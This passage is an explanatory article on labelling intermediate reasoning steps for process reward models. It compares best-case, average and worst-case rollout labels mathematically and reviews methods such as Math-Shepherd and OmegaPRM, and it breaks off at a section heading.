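# Best-case, average and worst-case success as labels for intermediate steps

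## What a label on an intermediate step can mean

Language models solve long problems by writing one step after another, and developers often train a second model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score each intermediate step or all the work up to that step. A PRM learns from labeled examples. Human experts can supply the labels by reading each step. A cheaper method has a language model finish the same partial solution several times and checks which completions are correct. The step's label can then record whether at least one completion was correct, what share were correct, or whether all were correct. A PRM learns to predict something different from each of these labels.

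Suppose a model solves the following problem line by line. A shop cuts the price of a coat by 20%, then cuts the reduced price by 25%, and the coat now costs £60. What was the original price? The answer is £100, since 0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60. The *prefix* is the solution up to and including the line being judged. A *rollout* is one sampled continuation from a prefix to a finished answer, and the *completer* is the model that produces the rollouts for labelling.

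### Why unfinished work needs a score

An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a complete solution. That can be enough for *best-of-N*, in which a model writes N solutions and an evaluator keeps the one it scores highest, but step scores can also help. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) multiplied together each solution's step scores and kept the solution with the highest product. With 100 candidates per question, on recent American school examinations and mathematics contests, this method picked the right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for an ORM.

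Search needs scores before a solution reaches its answer. Beam search, for example, uses them to choose which unfinished solutions to keep. A search that builds a tree also needs a *backup*, the rule for computing a node's value from the nodes or results below it. In reinforcement learning, a reward after every line gives the training algorithm more feedback than a single reward at the end.

A person overseeing the system has another reason to want step scores, because a right answer can rest on wrong reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured reasoning errors in solutions to grade-school math problems that had the right final answer. A check of the answer alone would pass all of these solutions, but the best earlier system had made a reasoning error in 14.0% of them, and the paper's best system in 3.4%.

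### Judging a step and predicting an ending

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use "PRM" only for a model that judges whether the current step is correct. They call a model that estimates the chance of later reaching a right answer a *value model*. They object that rollout labels introduce a value model's objective into the training of models that developers then use to judge steps.

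Other work uses the term PRM more loosely. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, apply it both to models that judge steps and to models that predict success, and define their own score as a probability of success. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, note both uses in a footnote and choose step correctness. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a PRM estimates whether a step is "useful or correct", but a step can be one without the other. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) objects that existing PRMs mix error detection with guidance towards the best path, and its own model predicts the errors in a step before predicting the reward. To know what a PRM's scores mean, a reader therefore has to find out how its developers produced the labels.

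An outcome-supervised reward model (ORM) can also work as a value model. Uesato and colleagues trained theirs to predict, after every line, whether the full solution would end in the reference answer, so its score on an unfinished solution estimates the chance of success. To their surprise, its predictions agreed more closely with human labels of step correctness than with the outcome labels it was trained on. Perhaps on easy problems the correct steps are mostly the same ones that are likely to lead to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to their dataset.

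### Three labels from the same rollouts

Suppose the completer generates K rollouts from a prefix. For each i from 1 to K, let zᵢ be 1 if rollout i ends in success and 0 otherwise.

- The *best-case label* is max(z₁, …, z_K). It is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds, otherwise 0.
- The *average label* is (z₁ + … + z_K) / K, the share of rollouts that succeed.
- The *worst-case label* is min(z₁, …, z_K). It is 1 only if all K rollouts succeed, otherwise 0.

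Many papers follow Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Math-Shepherd*, in calling the best-case label hard estimation and the average label soft estimation.

The average label estimates the *success probability*, p, which is the chance that one rollout by a named completer from a given prefix ends in success. Li and colleagues stress that it is only an estimate, because a second batch of rollouts from the same prefix could give a different share of successes.

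The completer has to be part of the definition, since a prefix that a strong model finishes easily may defeat a weak one. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, use this to split the error of a PRM in two. Let r be the PRM's score, p₁ the success probability for the completer that produced the labels, and p₂ the success probability for the model that will actually continue. Then

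r − p₂ = (r − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂).

The term r − p₁ measures how far the PRM's score is from the quantity its labels estimate, and p₁ − p₂ would remain even if the PRM had learned that quantity perfectly. Qiao and colleagues had a weak model, InternVL2.5-2B, continue each prefix 16 times and compared the share of successes with the scores of a PRM trained on existing rollout labels. The PRM's scores were too high on familiar kinds of problem, and by a larger margin on unfamiliar ones.

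*Optimism bias* is the amount by which a label or score exceeds the success probability of the system that will actually continue from the step. For a PRM's score r, it is r − p₂. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and it also depends on which system continues. If a PRM gives many prefixes a score of 0.7, and a strong completer finishes 70% of them correctly while a weak one finishes 40%, the PRM is calibrated only for the strong completer.

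### What counts as a correct step

*Step correctness* means the step contains no error, whatever happens after it. An annotator checks the step against the problem and the earlier steps, whereas all three rollout labels depend on the steps that follow.

In practice, human annotators judge where a step leads as well as whether it is correct. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Their annotators marked each step positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. Under their instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step must also make progress towards the solution. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators for the first "major mistake", which meant either a step with incorrect information or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution.

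Annotators also need a rule for the lines that follow an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) treats the correctness of each such line as ill-defined, because the line inherits the error. It labels whole prefixes instead, and a prefix that contains an error stays erroneous however it continues. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) labels single lines. A line that builds on a mistake is wrong, but a line that repairs the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct. For example, a solution to the coat problem might add the two percentages, get a strange price and then start again properly. The prefix rule would label every prefix from the error onward as erroneous, while the rule of Yang and colleagues would label the last lines as correct.

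Labels checked by machine still depend on what counts as an error. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each line of a proof with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and marks the first line that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a common test of error detection, is more lenient and counts a gap in the justification as an error only if it undermines the solution's validity. A line that is true but unjustified can therefore get different labels under the two conventions. In one example from *LeanPRM*, a mathematically sound line is labeled "incorrect" because the Lean code names a library lemma in a form that the checker does not accept.

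### A small tree worked by hand

Let P be the original price of the coat. A solver might open with line A or line B, and after line A it might write line C or line D. The completer continues four times from each of the four prefixes, with invented results:

| Last line of the prefix | Results of four rollouts | Best case | Average | Worst case | Line correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "After the first cut the coat costs 0.8P." | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 | yes |
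| B: "The two cuts take 45% off in all." | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | no |
| C (after A): "So 0.8P = 60 ÷ 0.75." | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| D (after A): "The first cut saved the buyer £25." | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |

Three of the four rollouts from line A take 25% off the reduced price and reach £100, and the fourth takes it off the original price. Line B is wrong because the second cut applies to the reduced price. Three rollouts build on the error and reach £109.09. The fourth also gets £109.09, but then rechecks the problem and finds £100. Line C is correct, and one division would give 0.8P = 80, but this completer is bad at dividing by decimals and multiplies instead in every rollout. Line D is false, since the first cut saved £20, but nothing later depends on it and all four rollouts ignore it.

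Step correctness has only two values, so it must match either the best-case or the worst-case label wherever those two differ. It matches the best-case label on A and the worst-case label on B. On C and D it contradicts all three labels. Of the three labels, only the average differs between A and B.

Every rollout label ranks D, the false line, higher than C. That ranking is right for someone who wants this completer to reach £100, but wrong for someone auditing the reasoning. A better completer would remove most of the difference between the two steps' labels, because it would also succeed from C.

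### Possible success and sampled success

Besides correctness and success probability, a label can describe *reachability*, which is whether any continuation of the prefix leads to success. An ideal best-case label would record reachability. The sampled best-case label records only whether at least one of K rollouts succeeded.

Researchers often read the sampled label as evidence of correctness. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, hold that in logical reasoning a prefix should count as correct if any rollout from it is correct. This is reasonable for a completer that never revises an earlier line, since correct arithmetic from "45% off in all" does not lead to £100. It does not hold when the completer can revise its own work, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) traces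 false positives to such self-correction.

The ideal best-case label is nearly useless for training a PRM on text. Luo and colleagues point out that a program playing Go has fewer than 361 possible moves at each turn, while a language model can produce an unlimited number of distinct next steps. One of these is always some version of "that is wrong, start again", followed by a correct solution. An unrestricted language model gives every possible next word a nonzero probability, so it could write this step unless it has run out of space or already submitted its answer. The ideal label is therefore 1 for almost every prefix, including all four in the table.

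The sampled label is informative only because K is limited and the completer is imperfect. It equals 1 with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance that a single rollout succeeds and K is the number of rollouts. A prefix with p = 0.05 gets the label 1 about 34% of the time with 8 rollouts and about 96% with 64.

The same formula applies to repeated attempts at whole problems, which *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026) measured on four benchmarks. Of the problems with no success in 8 attempts, 19.31% gained one by the 16th. Between 16 and 24 attempts, 0.43% did, and no more successes appeared up to 32. The remaining problems may still be solvable, since 32 attempts at a problem with p = 0.001 would all fail about 97% of the time.

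A step's label can also depend on the completer. Yang and colleagues used two completers, one built on Qwen2.5-7B and the other on LLaMA3.1-8B, to assign best-case labels to the steps of the same 1,000 solutions. The labels matched on only 79% of the steps, and agreement was lower in solutions with more steps.

Within these limits, the sampled results do reflect something real. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026) took failed attempts by the model Qwen3-4B at a 2026 mathematics contest, cut each attempt at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from every cut. In the attempts they plot, the success rate is high after early cuts, then drops sharply and stays low. Some of the late drop may come from the token limit, since a late cut leaves fewer tokens for starting over.

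But the low values depend on more than the text of the prefix. When Jeon and colleagues closed the model's turn and added a short instruction as a new user message, continuations from the same prefixes succeeded substantially more often. Inserting the same words into the model's own running text made little difference. The model could therefore succeed from many of these prefixes, even though it seldom did without intervention.

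*Re²* (2026) found a similar pattern by comparing accuracy from a truncated prefix with accuracy from the bare question. For most incorrect responses, accuracy had already dropped significantly when the prefix held only the first 20% of the text. The average label shows such a drop directly, but the best-case label usually stays at 1 until the chance of success, p, is close to zero. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.25, for example, eight rollouts will still produce the label 1 in 90% of cases.

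### Tasks with real dead ends

An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot recover it by writing "start again". In tasks where some actions can't be undone, the ideal best-case label is informative because it is 0 at every state from which success is impossible. Planning researchers call such a state a *dead end*. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) studies, among others, problems in which no plan is certain to avoid dead ends. One aim it sets for them is to find a plan with the highest probability of reaching the goal, using cost only to break ties.

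*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of dead end. A state is a dead end *for a policy* (a particular way of choosing actions) if that policy has no chance of reaching the goal from there. It is a dead end outright if no policy has any chance. Eight failures by one completer are some evidence that the prefix is a dead end for that completer, or close to one, but much weaker evidence that nobody could finish the work, as line C shows.

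*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) defines a patient's state as a dead end if every available treatment leads with certainty to death or to another dead end, and as a rescue state if at least one treatment leads with certainty to recovery or to another rescue state. In the second definition, "at least one" applies to the treatments the doctor can choose, while "with certainty" covers what the doctor cannot control. The best-case label over rollouts does not separate choice from chance, because one success in eight rollouts gives the label 1 whether it came from a better decision or from luck.

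## How labels are computed from sampled continuations

### The Math-Shepherd procedure

The standard way to turn rollouts into labels comes from Math-Shepherd, the method that Wang and colleagues developed to train a PRM without human annotators. They define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Measuring that potential takes only a completer and a set of problems with known answers:

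1. A generator model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program splits each solution into steps.
2. The completer samples K rollouts from the prefix that ends at each step.
3. A program compares the final answer of every rollout with the known answer.
4. The results of these comparisons give the step its best-case and average labels.
5. The PRM trains on the labelled steps.

In one of their examples, f is a polynomial of degree 4 with leading coefficient 1 and roots at 1, 2 and 3, and the problem is to find f(0) + f(4), which is 24. The sampled solution gives 20, so checking only its final answer would mark every step as wrong. Yet its first step correctly writes f(x) = (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − r), and two of three rollouts from that step reach 24. The step therefore gets a best-case label of 1 and an average label of 2/3.

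For training, Wang and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss. If y is the label and r is the PRM's score, the loss on one step is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

The loss is small when r is close to y and grows without limit as r approaches the wrong extreme.

To build their dataset, Wang and colleagues trained generators with 7 and 13 billion parameters and sampled 15 solutions per problem from each. The problems came from the training sets of GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). After removing duplicates, they had about 440,000 solutions, 170,000 for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. The completer, an open mathematics model called LLemma-7B, produced eight rollouts per step. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) puts the average solution in this dataset at six to seven steps, which implies 21 to 25 million rollouts. Wang and colleagues list this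 computation as a limitation, though they judge it much cheaper than human annotation.

They computed both labels but trained their PRM on the best-case one because a label with two values fits the ordinary training pipeline of a language model. After each step, the model learns to predict one of two special tokens, which stand for "has potential" and "no potential". The average label needs only a small change to this set-up. Li and colleagues, for example, score each step by the model's probability of "Yes" as against "No", and a cross-entropy loss can compare that score with any label between 0 and 1. Luo and colleagues used average labels for their main results.

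### The expected value of each label

A completer samples each rollout separately, so rollouts from the same prefix are independent. If each succeeds with probability p, all K fail with probability (1 − p)^K and all K succeed with probability p^K. The expected labels are therefore

- best case: 1 − (1 − p)^K
- average: p
- worst case: p^K

With a single rollout, all three equal p. The ORM of Uesato and colleagues learned from labels of this kind. With eight rollouts the three labels are far apart:

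| p | Best case, 1 − (1 − p)⁸ | Average, p | Worst case, p⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1492 | 0.02 | 0.0000 |
| 0.05 | 0.3366 | 0.05 | 0.0000 |
| 0.1 | 0.5695 | 0.1 | 0.0000 |
| 0.3 | 0.9424 | 0.3 | 0.0001 |
| 0.6 | 0.9993 | 0.6 | 0.0168 |
| 0.9 | 1.0000 | 0.9 | 0.4305 |

The best-case column separates hard prefixes from one another. Its expected label rises by 0.42 between p = 0.02 and p = 0.1, but by less than 0.001 between p = 0.6 and p = 0.9. The worst-case column separates easy prefixes instead. Its expected label is practically zero up to p = 0.3 and rises by 0.41 between p = 0.6 and p = 0.9.

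The slopes of the three formulas show where each label separates prefixes. The expected average label has slope 1 everywhere. The best-case label has slope K(1 − p)^(K−1), which for K = 8 is 8 at p = 0, falls to 1 at about p = 0.26 and is 0.013 at p = 0.6. It therefore enlarges differences between prefixes with p below about 0.26 and shrinks them above. The worst-case label has slope Kp^(K−1), the mirror image, so it enlarges differences only above about 0.74. The symmetry is exact because the worst-case label is 0 whenever at least one rollout fails, which makes it one minus the best-case label for failure.

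If the completer succeeds more often from one prefix than from another, the first prefix has the higher expected label under all three formulas. The formulas differ in how much of this order a PRM with limited accuracy preserves after learning the labels.

### What a perfectly trained predictor outputs

A training set usually holds one label per prefix, and a best-case label is either 0 or 1. The PRM nevertheless learns a number in between, because it sees many similar prefixes with different labels. Let m be the expected label of a prefix. The expected cross-entropy loss for a score r is

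−m log r − (1 − m) log(1 − r).

The derivative of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to the prediction r is −m/r + (1 − m)/(1 − r), where m is the expected value of the label y. This derivative is zero exactly when r = m. Expected squared error is also minimized at r = m, because it equals the variance of y plus (m − r)². A perfectly trained predictor therefore outputs the expected label under either loss. Developers use both losses, and Zhang and colleagues trained with cross-entropy on best-case labels and with squared error on average labels.

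The table above therefore also gives the ideal PRM scores. For a prefix with p = 0.1, a PRM trained perfectly on average labels outputs 0.10, while one trained perfectly on best-case labels from eight rollouts outputs 0.57. The second score is the probability that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds. Reading it as the chance that the next attempt succeeds overestimates that chance by 0.47, even if the completer makes the attempt.

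In principle a user could undo the distortion. Solving r = 1 − (1 − p)^K for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − r)^(1/K),

which turns 0.57 back into 0.10. In practice this works only for low scores. With K = 8, a score of 0.99 corresponds to p = 0.44 and a score of 0.999 to p = 0.58, so every success probability from 0.44 to 1 lies within the last hundredth of the scale. Few trained models are accurate to that degree.

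The formula also fails when the PRM cannot distinguish prefixes with different success probabilities. Suppose half of a group of similar-looking prefixes have p = 0 and the other half have p = 0.2. A PRM trained on average labels outputs the group's mean success probability, 0.1, for every prefix. A PRM trained on best-case labels outputs the mean of 0 and 0.83, about 0.42, which the formula converts to 0.065 instead of 0.1.

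### Noise and the choice of K

Over repeated batches of K rollouts from the same prefix, the labels have these variances:

- best case: (1 − p)^K × [1 − (1 − p)^K]
- average: p(1 − p)/K
- worst case: p^K × (1 − p^K)

For p = 0.1 and K = 8, the best-case label has a variance of 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25 for any label between 0 and 1. The average label has a variance of 0.011, or a standard deviation of about 0.11. The worst-case label has almost no variance here because it is almost always 0.

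Neither a low variance nor a steep slope is enough to make a label informative. All three labels are computed from the same count of successes, so the best-case and worst-case labels can't contain more information about p than the count does. The best-case label loses little information when p is small, because a label of 1 then nearly always means exactly one success. It loses more when p is large, because a 1 can then stand for any count from one to eight. Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely an unknown quantity can be estimated from data. The fraction of it that the best-case label keeps equals the probability that a label of 1 came from exactly one success. With eight rollouts, that fraction is 93% at p = 0.02, 67% at 0.1, 21% at 0.3 and below 1% at 0.6. The best-case label therefore puts hard prefixes further apart on the scale but doesn't measure them any better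 than the average label does.

Raising K makes the average label more precise, but it makes a positive best-case label easier to get. For a prefix with p = 0.1, the expected average label is 0.1 for every K, and its standard deviation falls from 0.15 with 4 rollouts to 0.11 with 8 and 0.04 with 64. The expected best-case label rises from 0.34 to 0.57 to 0.999 over the same values of K. The easier criterion may partly explain why Wang and colleagues, checking best-case labels against human ones, saw accuracy decline beyond four rollouts. A developer can therefore pool average labels from datasets with different K, but best-case labels with different K are not comparable.

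A developer with a limited budget has to divide it between more solutions and more rollouts per step. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) notes that more solutions give the PRM more training data, while more rollouts make each step's label more accurate. For average labels, using few rollouts per step adds noise but no bias, because the expected label is p even with one rollout. For best-case labels, using fewer rollouts also makes a step less likely to be labelled correct, which changes what the PRM learns.

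When every prefix has the same number of rollouts, K, training on the observed share of successes with cross-entropy is the standard maximum-likelihood way to fit the counts. If s of K rollouts succeed, the probability of that count under a success probability r is proportional to r^s(1 − r)^(K−s). The negative logarithm of this probability is K times the cross-entropy between the share s/K and r, plus a constant. This equivalence qualifies Li and colleagues' objection that training on the share treats a noisy estimate as if it were the true success probability.

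The BetaPRM model adds a second output. For each prefix, it predicts a Beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of p with mean μ and concentration κ. A larger κ means a narrower curve. Training maximises the probability of the observed count, averaged over the curve, so a narrow curve in the wrong place gives a larger loss than a wide one. Because this formula already accounts for the randomness of a finite batch, the width reflects how much p varies among prefixes that the model cannot distinguish. A single score hides this variation, as in the example with p = 0 and p = 0.2.

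### Thresholds between the extremes

Best-case and worst-case labels are the lowest and highest settings of a threshold on the number of successful rollouts. *Learning to Reason via Self-Iterative Process Feedback for Small Language Models* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2024) samples K = 8 rollouts per step and labels the step as correct if more than δ of them succeed. Setting δ = 0 gives the best-case label, which requires at least one success, and δ = K − 1 gives the worst-case label, which requires all K rollouts to succeed.

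The threshold δ determines which prefixes the label separates. The label's expected value rises most steeply at p = δ/(K − 1), which is 0 for the best-case label and 1 for the worst-case label. A rule that requires at least four successes in eight (δ = 3) is steepest near p = 0.43. Under this rule, prefixes with p = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 receive the label 1 with probabilities of 0.005, 0.19 and 0.83. A PRM trained on these labels learns those probabilities, so its scores are lower than p for hard prefixes and higher than p for easy ones.

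A fixed threshold on the success rate doesn't account for how hard a question is for the completer, and a completer that rarely solves a question will also fail from many correct prefixes. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the completer's success rate from the prefix by its success rate from the bare question, and labels a step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. If a completer solves one question 20% of the time and succeeds from a prefix of it 15% of the time, the ratio is 0.75 and the label is 1. If it solves another question 90% of the time but succeeds from a prefix only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.33 and the label is 0, because the completer does much worse with the prefix than without it. No fixed threshold on the success rate could produce these two labels, since the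 second prefix has the higher rate.

Sun and colleagues also replace the plain count with a sum that weights each rollout by the logarithm of its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the completer. They argue that counting depends too much on chance when there are few rollouts. But the completer already produces likelier rollouts more often, so the unweighted share is correct on average.

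*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar ratio but doesn't convert it to a binary label. It divides the average label by the completer's success rate on the question and caps the result at 1. This rescaled label applies from two steps before the first step with no successful rollout, because that step often comes slightly after the actual error. Earlier steps keep the best-case label.

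### Stopping at the first failure

Many datasets do not label every step. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per step and removed all steps after the first one labeled 0. They reasoned that the validity of steps after an error does not matter, and that keeping these steps might confuse the model in training.

The removal makes the dataset sensitive to chance. Suppose a ten-step solution to a hard question has no errors, and the completer has p = 0.3 from every prefix. The chance that all eight rollouts fail from a given prefix is only 5.8%, but the chance that this happens for at least one of the ten prefixes is 45%, and the steps after that prefix are then removed. The steps after the correct line C in the coat example would be removed in the same way.

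When only the first failing step matters, OmegaPRM, the algorithm of Luo and colleagues, uses binary search to find it without testing every prefix. It starts with a solution that ends in a wrong answer and samples rollouts from the midpoint. If any rollout succeeds, the algorithm treats the first half as correct and searches the second half. If none succeeds, it searches the first half. It repeats this until the remaining piece is short enough to count as one step. For a solution with M steps and k rollouts per test, the number of rollouts grows with k log M instead of kM.

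In one example, the search tests the prefixes of four, six and seven steps and finds success shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0, so the error is in step 7. With eight rollouts per test, this takes 24 rollouts, while testing the first seven prefixes in order would take 56. The example also shows why the search relies on the best-case label. The average label rose between steps 4 and 6, just before the error, so a search for its first drop could have ended at the wrong step.

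Luo and colleagues state that the search assumes no false positives or negatives, and a single unlucky batch of rollouts can make it fail. At a correct midpoint with p = 0.1, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time. The search then moves to the first half and never tests the second. To make such cases rarer, Luo and colleagues first ran 32 rollouts on each of 12,000 training questions and discarded those the model always or never solved.

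The algorithm also keeps the rollouts from each test. It can then search the ones that ended in a wrong answer, and the stored prefixes gradually form a tree. It gives priority to wrong rollouts from prefixes with a high success share, because the model should have been able to avoid the mistakes in them. It also favours short rollouts and prefixes it has visited less often. When two next steps follow the same prefix, the pair can be given a label. If their success shares are a and b, the label is (1 + a − b)/2, which is the chance that the first step wins when each gets one rollout and a coin toss settles ties.

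Luo and colleagues report that OmegaPRM produced 15 million data points with the same computing budget that produced 200,000 when every step was labelled, a 75-fold gain. Binary search can explain only part of this gain, because they aimed to cut each solution into about 16 pieces, and the search then needs four tests instead of 16. They also credit the reuse of rollouts.

Sun and colleagues measured the saving from the search alone. They located the first failing step in the same 800 flawed solutions by three methods:

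| Method | Steps tested | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
| Binary search | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary search | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Binary search used 36% fewer rollouts than testing the steps in order. The reduction is modest because solutions in the dataset have only about ten steps, and testing in order can stop at the first failure, which came after about five tests. The adaptive version of binary search starts earlier in the solution for hard questions and later for easy ones, because Sun and colleagues had found that errors come earlier in hard questions. This barely reduced the number of steps tested. Nearly all of the further reduction came from using fewer rollouts per test on average. The other two methods always used 48 per test, while the adaptive version used between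 16 and 72, stopping once it had at least ten successes.

### Spending rollouts where they are needed

Some solutions may not need rollouts. Eight rollouts for each of ten steps come to 80 per solution, which Ding and colleagues consider too much computation for solutions that already have the right answer. If the model usually solves the question, they accept every step of such a solution as correct. They test steps only in solutions with wrong answers, again on questions that the model usually solves. They report that this method, with a completer of 1.5 billion parameters, takes 6% of the usual computation.

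Ma and colleagues vary the number of rollouts from step to step. With a fixed K, labels are least precise for prefixes with p near 0.5, because the variance of the average label, p(1 − p)/K, is largest there. Their method, Adaptive Monte Carlo Search, begins with six rollouts per prefix and sorts them into three clusters by length and the model's confidence in them. For each cluster it computes a Wilson interval, a confidence interval for a proportion that also works for small samples. It then samples more rollouts in proportion to the uncertainty of the least certain cluster. Sampling stops when the overall uncertainty falls to 0.1, when every cluster's uncertainty is low enough, or at 32 rollouts.

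The final estimate is the average of the clusters' success rates, weighted by the number of rollouts in each cluster. This equals the share of all rollouts that succeeded, so the clusters affect when sampling stops but not how the results are combined.

Prefixes with an estimated success probability between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20.0 rollouts on average, compared with 6.9 for those below 0.2 and 7.1 for those above 0.8. Ma and colleagues compare these averages with a fixed budget of 16, so the method saves rollouts overall only if enough prefixes lie near the extremes. The estimates at the extremes also remain uncertain despite the early stop. After seven failures in seven rollouts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success probability is 0 to 0.35.

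Reinforcement learning raises the same problem for whole questions, because a model in training makes several attempts at each one. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) predicts the model's success probability on every question before sampling, then divides the budget to reduce noise in the training signal. The predictions have to stay accurate as the model changes after every update. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) instead samples a few attempts and uses the results to decide whether to commit to the question, abandon it or continue sampling. It argues that the best amount of evidence depends on the results so far and generally lies between zero and the full budget.

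A rollout allocation that works well for the average label can work poorly for the best-case label. Near p = 0, the average label has little variance, so a few rollouts are enough for Ma and colleagues, who train their PRM on average labels. But the best-case label is most sensitive to K in this region. A prefix with p = 0.05 has a 26% chance of at least one success in six rollouts and an 81% chance in 32. If K varies from prefix to prefix, two prefixes with the same p can have very different chances of a best-case label of 1, and the PRM has no information about how many rollouts produced each label.

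## When the label misjudges the step

Developers often use the best-case label as a cheap substitute for human judgement of whether a step is correct. The label can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a faulty step labelled 1 because at least one rollout still reaches the right answer. A *false negative* is a sound step labelled 0 because every rollout goes wrong later. In the coat example, lines B and D are false positives and line C is a false negative.

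The completer repaired the mistake in line B once and ignored the one in line D. A rollout can also reach the right answer by luck, for instance when a second error cancels the first. Right answers with faulty reasoning are not rare, even among strong models. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. Of the 154 solutions with the right answer, 24 contained a genuine error.

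Step correctness is an imperfect standard, because careful judges disagree about it. In the same study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two language models labelled all of them through a structured debate. The physicists and the models agreed 79.3% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. When both named a first faulty step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time. School mathematics is easier to judge than these solutions, but some of the apparent noise in rollout labels probably comes from the human labels.

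### More rollouts and stronger completers

Suppose a completer succeeds with probability p from a sound step and with probability q from a faulty one. We call q the *repair rate*, although it also includes successes that come from luck rather than repair. With K rollouts, the best-case label gives a false negative on the sound step with probability (1 − p)^K and a false positive on the faulty step with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Raising K therefore makes false negatives rarer and false positives more common. A stronger completer has the same effect if it raises both p and q.

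The table compares a weak completer (p = 0.2, q = 0.02) with a strong one (p = 0.7, q = 0.2). The rates are invented, and the accuracy columns assume equal numbers of sound and faulty steps.

| K | Weak: false negatives | Weak: false positives | Weak: accuracy | Strong: false negatives | Strong: false positives | Strong: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 4% | 66% | 9% | 36% | 78% |
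| 4 | 41% | 8% | 76% | 1% | 59% | 70% |
| 12 | 7% | 22% | 86% | 0% | 93% | 53% |
| 32 | 0% | 48% | 76% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The weak completer's labels are most accurate with 12 rollouts, and the strong completer's with 2. Even then, the strong completer's labels are less accurate, because its repair rate is ten times the weak completer's while its success rate from sound steps is only 3.5 times as high. If its repair rate were also 2%, its labels would be 96% accurate with 4 rollouts.

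Measured repair rates can be higher than these. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two small reasoning models on questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. They took the conclusion of a correct solution, deleted the sentences that gave away the answer, and inserted the rest as the model's first reasoning step. In a second version, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the unaltered step and 28.5% from the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

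If these rates held for every question, eight rollouts would give the altered step a best-case label of 1 in 93% of cases with the DeepSeek model and 98% with Qwen3-8B. The average label would still separate the two versions clearly. With the DeepSeek model, it would be about 0.95 for the original step and 0.29 for the altered one. But the published rates are averages over questions. If the DeepSeek model always repaired the error on 28.5% of questions and never on the others, the share of false positives would stay at 28.5% however many rollouts it produced. The true share for this model lies between 28.5% and 93%. Liao and colleagues also had the models continue after the word "Alternatively", a cue to try a different approach that may have raised the repair rates.

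### Math-Shepherd's audit

Wang and colleagues checked their labels by annotating 160 steps from the GSM8K training set by hand and labelling the same steps with completers of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using up to 256 rollouts. With the largest completer, the best-case label agreed with the human one on 86% of steps at four rollouts, and agreement fell with more rollouts. They attribute the fall to false positives, which fits the pattern in the table above. With only 160 steps, the margin of error around 86% is about five percentage points, so the number of rollouts at which agreement peaks is uncertain.

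They also measured the cross-entropy between the rollout labels and the human ones. As the number of rollouts rose, the average labels moved steadily closer to the human distribution, while the best-case labels did not. The measure itself may explain part of this difference, because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, and a best-case label is always exactly 0 or 1, while an average over many rollouts seldom is.

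Larger completers gave better labels in this audit, unlike in the invented example. The completers were fine-tuned on worked solutions to mathematics problems and probably seldom revised earlier lines, so extra ability mostly reduced false negatives. Familiarity with the questions also helped, as a completer's labels became markedly worse when Wang and colleagues removed the audited questions from its training data.

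Sun and colleagues made a similar check on 1,000 steps from PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' dataset of human labels. Some steps that the annotators marked as wrong still had successful rollouts, so the best-case rule would accept them. Sun and colleagues used this comparison to choose the cut-off of 0.5 for their ratio rule. They report that even a cut-off picked at random between 0 and 1 would separate right from wrong steps better than the best-case rule.

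### Rejecting rollouts that repair the step

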